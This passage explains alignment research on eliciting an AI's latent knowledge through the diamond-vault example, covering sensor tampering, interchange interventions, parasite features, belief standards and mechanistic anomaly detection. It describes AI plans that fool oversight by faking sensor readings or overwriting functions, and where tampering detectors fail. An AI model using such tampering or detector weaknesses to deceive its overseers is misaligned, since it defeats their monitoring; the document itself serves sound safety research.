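More sensors can reduce R. Suppose the owner adds a scale under the diamond and a device that measures how the diamond bends light, and each misses one in 100 of the fakes that get past the other sensors. Together they lower f from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰. In the hardest task, the chance that the accepted plan is false then falls from 99% to about 1%.

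This calculation is valid only if the sensors fail independently. They may do so when they break, but a search can find a plan that defeats all of them at once. Some programs in the vault benchmark replace the whole vault with a fake one that has similar properties, and others overwrite Python's print function, which reports all three measurements. The same overwrite would also falsify a fourth measurement that used the print function.

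Extra sensors also give a clumsy plan more ways to leave evidence. *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, a post about the same project, points out that if an AI hacks one of two cameras, their pictures will conflict. The post concedes that some kinds of tampering may never leave evidence, even when they fail. If there is a thief, evidence of tampering is also ambiguous, because the AI may have fought off an attack on the cameras or the attack may have succeeded.

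Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. They think the method may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they consider it dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI meant to guard it.

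## Tests that separate an identity from a correlation

Extra sensors give the owner more outward signs of the diamond, but a plan can produce those signs even when the diamond is gone. Mixed fitting can separate two properties if someone has correct labels for cases where they differ, but the owner has no labels for thefts that nobody noticed. The owner could also experiment on the state that the translator reads to examine how the AI uses it, which can sometimes separate the properties using ordinary cases.

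### Swapping one state for another

A probe can find a state that accompanies a property even if the network doesn't use that state. To check whether the network uses it, researchers change the state and see whether the output changes as it should. The standard experiment is the interchange intervention, which *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with addition.

Suppose a language model can add two-digit numbers, and a researcher thinks it does so the way children learn to: add the ones digits, carry 1 if the result is more than 9, then add the tens digits and the carried 1. The researcher has found a state that seems to mean "carry 1". The test has five steps:

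1. Choose a first sum, 27 + 64. The answer is 91, and there is a 1 to carry because 7 + 4 = 11.
2. Run the model on a second sum, 18 + 11, which has nothing to carry, and record the candidate state.
3. Work out on paper what the first answer would be without the carry. The ones digit is still 1, but the tens digit is now 2 + 6 = 8, so the answer would be 81.
4. Run the model on 27 + 64, replace the candidate state with the recorded one, and let the model finish.
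5. Compare its answer with the prediction. An answer of 81 supports the hypothesis, while 91 means that the swap made no difference.

Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The share of answers that match the prediction is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, one of which is supposed to carry the variable. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations on the two inputs, they compute φ(h₁) and φ(h₂), copy the chosen coordinate from the second to the first, and apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations that the network can continue from. Training adjusts φ to make the outputs match the predictions as often as possible. The simplest maps only rotate the space of activations.

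In the vault example, swapping states between nights could separate two properties that always go together in training. Suppose the predictor forecasts both tonight's video and what the owner will find on opening the vault tomorrow. The translator renders a certain state as "the diamond is in the vault", but the state might represent only what the video shows. To test this, we can copy the state from a night when the owner has openly taken the diamond to a jeweller into a night when the diamond is in place. If the state represents where the diamond is, the forecast for tomorrow should change to an empty vault. If it represents only what the video shows, the forecast of tonight's video should change, but the forecast for tomorrow should still be that the owner finds the diamond.

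There is no thief on either night, yet the two hypotheses predict different results. But the test requires the AI to make some prediction that depends on the diamond and not on the picture. The swap may also put the network into a combination of states it never reaches on its own, where its output may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

### Maps that are too flexible

An alignment map is itself a learned link between two vocabularies, and it can go wrong in the same way as a translator. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ may be any reversible function, any network can pass the test for any algorithm that solves its task, under five assumptions:

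- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If a layer keeps the whole input, φ can compute from it whatever the algorithm would, including whether there is a 1 to carry. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can select activations that make the rest of the network give the predicted answer. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation itself, whatever method the network uses.

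The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and later breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. With a flexible map, the swaps matched this algorithm 100% of the time in language models with random weights. In a simpler task, random networks reached more than 80%.

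Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that if any matching of physical states to computational ones is allowed, saying that an object carries out a computation means almost nothing. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the theorem as an even stronger argument of this type. They accept both the theorem and the conclusion that every such network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that this explains much, because a good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs.

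Their example is a child who sees two pairs of pictures and must say whether both pairs match or both differ. Suppose the child succeeds with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the state we took to mean "same" means at most "same, for faces".

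Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible map scored poorly when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it gives no reason to expect a map learned from some inputs to work on others. So a swap test is much better evidence if its inputs are unlike those used to train the map. But a map that passes with new names may still fail on new kinds of sentences, or in cases that no tester thought of.

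Another reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The training history of one model with 410 million parameters gives this some support. The model began to learn the task with the names at about step 3,000. A flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before the model had learned anything, while a linear map's score roughly followed the model's own success. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict how models would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency. However, Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify their preference for linear maps, and a linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's own score on the task.

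### Two unrelated directions joined together

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can fail too. Its first example is a deliberately absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent model of English follows this rule, but a swap can make a model appear to follow it.

For example, suppose two numbers in the model's activations matter. The first, g, is −2 if the subject is a man and +2 if it is a woman. The second, n, controls the verb. The model continues with "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n is −1. Nothing in the model connects g to the verb.

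Now suppose φ rotates these two numbers by 45 degrees, giving the coordinates (g + n)/√2 and (g − n)/√2. The state (g, n) is (−2, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (2, −1) for "The woman next to the counter". If the researcher copies the first coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's, that coordinate changes from −3/√2 to 1/√2, and the second stays at −1/√2. Converting back gives g = 0 and n = +1, so the model now continues with "are".

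The swap turned a difference in g into a change in n through a connection that exists only in the map. This makes it look as if the information that the subject is a woman made the verb plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

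The addition example was less obviously absurd, because an earlier benchmark had treated "carry 1" as a plausible variable for a model to use. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.1% of two-digit sums correctly, but researchers had failed to find the carry using rotations alone. A slightly more flexible map, which could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, yielded a state that passed the swap test.

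Three further checks suggest that this state was a parasite:

- Removing the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
- The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a real feature, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects, the two directions could line up.
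- The same technique could link the carry to changes in the answer other than 10, whereas a real carry always changes it by 10.

The removal test isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but it helps to show whether a model depends on a state in its normal work. A successful swap shows only that changing the state in a certain way can control the output. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all the matching interventions, this alone doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

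### Four standards for a belief

A translator that reports what an AI takes to be true needs a state that works something like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for such a state. A state can meet each one to some degree, and a property that merely accompanies truth could meet several of them.

| Standard | What it requires | Could a mere correlate meet it? |
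|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks statements correctly where the model should have true beliefs | Yes, if it matches truth on the statements tested |
| Coherence | The markings are logically consistent and survive rewording | Yes, if it follows one consistent picture of the world |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for every subject | Yes, if it accompanies truth in every subject tested |
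| Use | The model relies on the state as a belief when producing its output | Only if the model relies on the correlate in that way |

A correlate of truth can easily meet the **accuracy** criterion, because testers can only use statements whose truth is settled. On such statements, truth coincides with being easy to verify online and with being accepted by scientists. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example from their earlier work on probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained. The probes had done well on statements without negations, such as "Penguins can fly". When the test included negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes could train on other negated sentences.

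**Coherence** can be tested without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. Checking whether a state marks exactly one of these claims as true could expose a state that means "accepted by scientists", since scientists accept neither. The test would not expose a state that records what one consistent, well-informed person believes. Herrmann and Levinstein make the general point that truth in any one imagined world is as coherent as truth in ours. A human simulator that copies a careful viewer could therefore pass, even when a photograph of the diamond fools the viewer.

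**Uniformity** matters because it would let researchers train a probe on topics they can check and use it on topics they can't. But the viewer in the previous example has beliefs about doors, guards and diamonds, so a state that records those beliefs could also be uniform.

The **use** test rules out correlates that the model ignores. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and it starts recommending a newspaper instead, this suggests that the model was using the state as a belief. But what a model does with a belief also depends on its aims. A model can use true beliefs to inform people or to deceive them, so researchers who don't know its aims can't predict exactly how its output will change.

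A correlate may also help a model predict text. A language model learns from text that people write, and what people believe often predicts the next word better than what is true. A state that records human opinion could therefore affect many of the model's outputs. To rule out that a state records opinion, researchers have to change the state and check a prediction that depends on the facts and not on anyone's opinion, such as the forecast of what the owner will find tomorrow.

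Geiger and colleagues use three similar conditions, taken from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding. A state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition is hard to test. If a network wrongly treats two different faces as the same, its state may have misrepresented them, or it may have correctly represented a slightly different property, "the same, or this particular pair". This is the "dog or fox" problem again, and swapping states can't solve it because both descriptions predict the same outputs. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler description may be the better explanation, partly because it is more likely to help with new cases.

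### Agreement under described changes

Christiano considered a different way to favour the intended map. People can describe a change to a situation in words, such as "suppose the camera had turned a little to the left", and imagine the result. An AI with a good world model should be able to represent that result too. A correct translation should give the same result whether we apply the change before translating or after.

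Let t be a described change. Write f′(t, s′) for the AI state that results from applying t to the AI state s′, and f(t, s) for the human state that results from applying it to the human state s. Christiano's condition is roughly

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

On the left, the AI's model makes the change, and then the map translates the result. On the right, the map translates first, and then the human model makes the change.

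The hacked camera example shows why this favours the intended map. Let s′ be the state in which there is no cat in the room but the camera shows a recording of one, and let t be "suppose nobody had hacked the camera".

- **Intended map, c.** In the AI's model, the change gives an empty room with a working camera, which c translates as "no cat, camera working". If c translates first, it gives "no cat, camera hacked", and undoing the hack again gives "no cat, camera working". The two sides agree.
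- **Indirect map, c\*.** Changing first again gives an empty room with a working camera. The camera would show this, so c\* translates it as "no cat". Translating first gives "cat, camera working" with a probability of 99.9%, because that is what a viewer of the recording would conclude. Supposing that nobody hacked the camera changes nothing in that case, so the result is still "cat". The two sides disagree.

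The condition doesn't require anyone to know whether there was a cat, so developers could apply it to cases that nobody can label. Like the proposal to penalise sudden jumps, it relies on the indirect map treating neighbouring situations very differently.

The trouble is that the developers need f′, and nobody can write it down. They would have to train it, and they have no examples of what an AI state should become when nobody has hacked the camera. If training rewards only agreement between the two sides, there is a way to cheat:

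1. Translate the AI state into human terms with the indirect map.
2. Make the change in the human model.
3. Choose an AI state that the indirect map would translate into the result.

If f′ works like this, the indirect map also satisfies the condition. In the example, f′ would turn an empty room with a hacked camera into a room with a cat, just because someone had undone the hack. Christiano found it very hard to learn any relationship between AI states without relying on the indirect map in this way. The swap test with flexible maps has a similar weakness, since an equation constrains c very little if training can choose f′ to fit it.

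The condition would be a stronger test if f′ came from the AI's own world model. This is possible for some changes, such as when the owner alters the proposed actions, because the AI then computes the new state itself and nobody has to train f′. But "suppose nobody had hacked the camera" changes an event that may not appear anywhere in the input, so developers could make that change inside the AI only if they knew which part of the state represents the hack. Christiano also considered relying on the structure of the states, for instance by treating a change to only a few bits as a small change in the world, but thought such assumptions were brittle.

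### Warning of an unusual cause

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on a method that needs no translation of the AI's states. ARC's November 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the method to the model that predicts the vault's video, to catch predictions that depend on tampering.

On an ordinary night, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because it represents a diamond sitting in front of a working camera. If a thief plays a recording, the model may predict the same picture, but because it represents the recording. The prediction is the same while the process behind it is different. The proposal has two steps:

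1. On training cases without tampering, find the normal explanation inside the model for its prediction that the diamond will appear.
2. On a new case, check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, warn the owner.

The explanation in step 1 doesn't have to be understandable to people, as long as a computer can check whether it applies. This amounts to asking, case by case, what maintains the link between picture and diamond. Causey's test also relies on explanations of this kind, but it uses them to classify a link, whereas the detector only has to flag cases where the usual explanation no longer applies. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues about training on behaviour alone doesn't rule out this method, because the method looks inside the model.

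*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) turns the idea into a precise problem. A defender has a trained network and a trusted set of inputs on which it behaves normally, but knows nothing about how it was trained. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output comes from the same mechanisms as the trusted outputs. The paper uses influence functions, which estimate how much two inputs depend on the same network parameters. If the output on a new input depends on quite different parameters from the trusted outputs, the method flags it as suspect.

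The models of Johnston and colleagues answer correctly for one set of names and follow a faulty rule for another. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, describes the rule as a fallible method that the model applies consistently. The rule often gives the correct answer, and in those cases only the process is unusual. These cases can be used to test whether detectors respond to the process or just to wrong answers.

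The best detector on Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.964 when the rule and the correct method gave different answers, and 0.926 when they gave the same one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.766 and 0.806. The detector was therefore not simply reacting to errors, but it may have been reacting to the names, which a thief's plan would not include. The names in the test were new to the detector, but the model had learned during its own training which ones called for the faulty rule, and its activations could reflect this.

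That detector could also use the unlabelled test questions, but an owner who wants to catch the first theft needs a detector that has seen only trusted cases. The best of these averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Scores also varied widely by task. The average over all the detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 on five arithmetic tasks, but 0.49 on Mistral and 0.53 on Llama for judging whether a text was positive or negative. That is about as good as guessing, although the models had clearly learned to follow the faulty rule on that task.

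Most of the detectors measured how far a new input's activations lay from the trusted ones. Others came closer to ARC's idea, and to testing what caused the answer, by estimating how much the answer would change if the activity of particular parts of the network were replaced. On Mistral, the best detectors of each type did about equally well, while on Llama the distance-based type did slightly better. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* likewise reports that methods designed to examine mechanisms did not consistently beat those that used only activations. Examining whole batches of cases worked better than judging them one at a time, but an owner who must decide tonight whether to trust one plan has no batch to examine.

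Johnston and colleagues also found that no detector did well where the activations for the two sets of names were barely separated. So the detectors that have succeeded so far respond to large differences in activations, and they could miss a theft that leaves most of the activations unchanged.

Even a perfect detector of unusual processes could still be wrong about theft. A stronger AI may protect the diamond in a new way, and the detector would flag that too. If tampering went unnoticed in the trusted cases, the detector would treat it as normal. When thefts are rare, false alarms also matter. Suppose thefts happen on one night in 10,000, and the detector flags 90% of them along with 5% of ordinary nights. Only about one alarm in 560 would be a theft. The owner could refuse every flagged plan, but would then lose any good plan that works in an unfamiliar way.

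### When two world models must share a variable

All of these methods assume that the AI's world model contains something that corresponds to the human term. In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell gave conditions under which it must. They considered two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain the observations with different latent (hidden) variables.

Split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ (lambda) is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

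- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose a flask of gas has 10²² molecules in each half. We can learn about the motions of the molecules in one half from those in the other because both halves have the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, the motions in one half give us almost no further information about those in the other. We can determine the temperature to about one part in 100 billion from the mean energy of the molecules in either half.

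The theorem is that if Λ is natural in one agent's model, any variable M in the other agent's model that satisfies mediation must determine Λ. When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short:

1. By redundancy, we can calculate Λ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone.
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know M, so the results of the two calculations are independent too.
3. But both results are Λ, so they are always equal. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary. Each value of M therefore allows only one value of Λ.

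If M is also natural, Λ determines M too, and the agents can translate in both directions. To explain why the two halves of a flask resemble each other, even someone who had never heard of temperature would need a variable that determines it. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

The result still holds approximately when the conditions do. In terms of information, measured in bits,

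H(Λ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ that remains once we know M. The first term on the right is how much information the two parts still share given M, and the other two are the uncertainties about Λ given each part alone. If all three terms on the right are small, M nearly determines Λ.

The conditions are realistic for many everyday objects. A diamond on a pedestal affects every frame of the video, the reading on a scale and the reports of anyone who walks past, so two separate sets of observations will usually agree on whether it is there. An AI that predicted all these observations well would probably have a variable that indicates whether the diamond is there.

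The theorem's conditions are much less realistic for the cases that worry the owner. The agents have to make the same predictions, but the owner wants the AI because it predicts some things better than people can. Redundancy about the diamond also fails when a thief fools every sensor, because neither part of the observations reveals that the diamond has gone. The sensor readings are still redundant, so the theorem may guarantee a shared variable for the appearance of a diamond but not for the diamond itself.

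The approximate version doesn't remove this difficulty, because its bound is an average over the distribution of cases. A variable that took the value "present" on every night when the diamond was there or a thief had taken it would stay within a bound of 0.01 bits if thefts happened about once in 1,160 nights. Even where the conditions hold exactly, the theorem shows only that a correct translation exists for cases that can occur under the distribution, and developers still have to find it.
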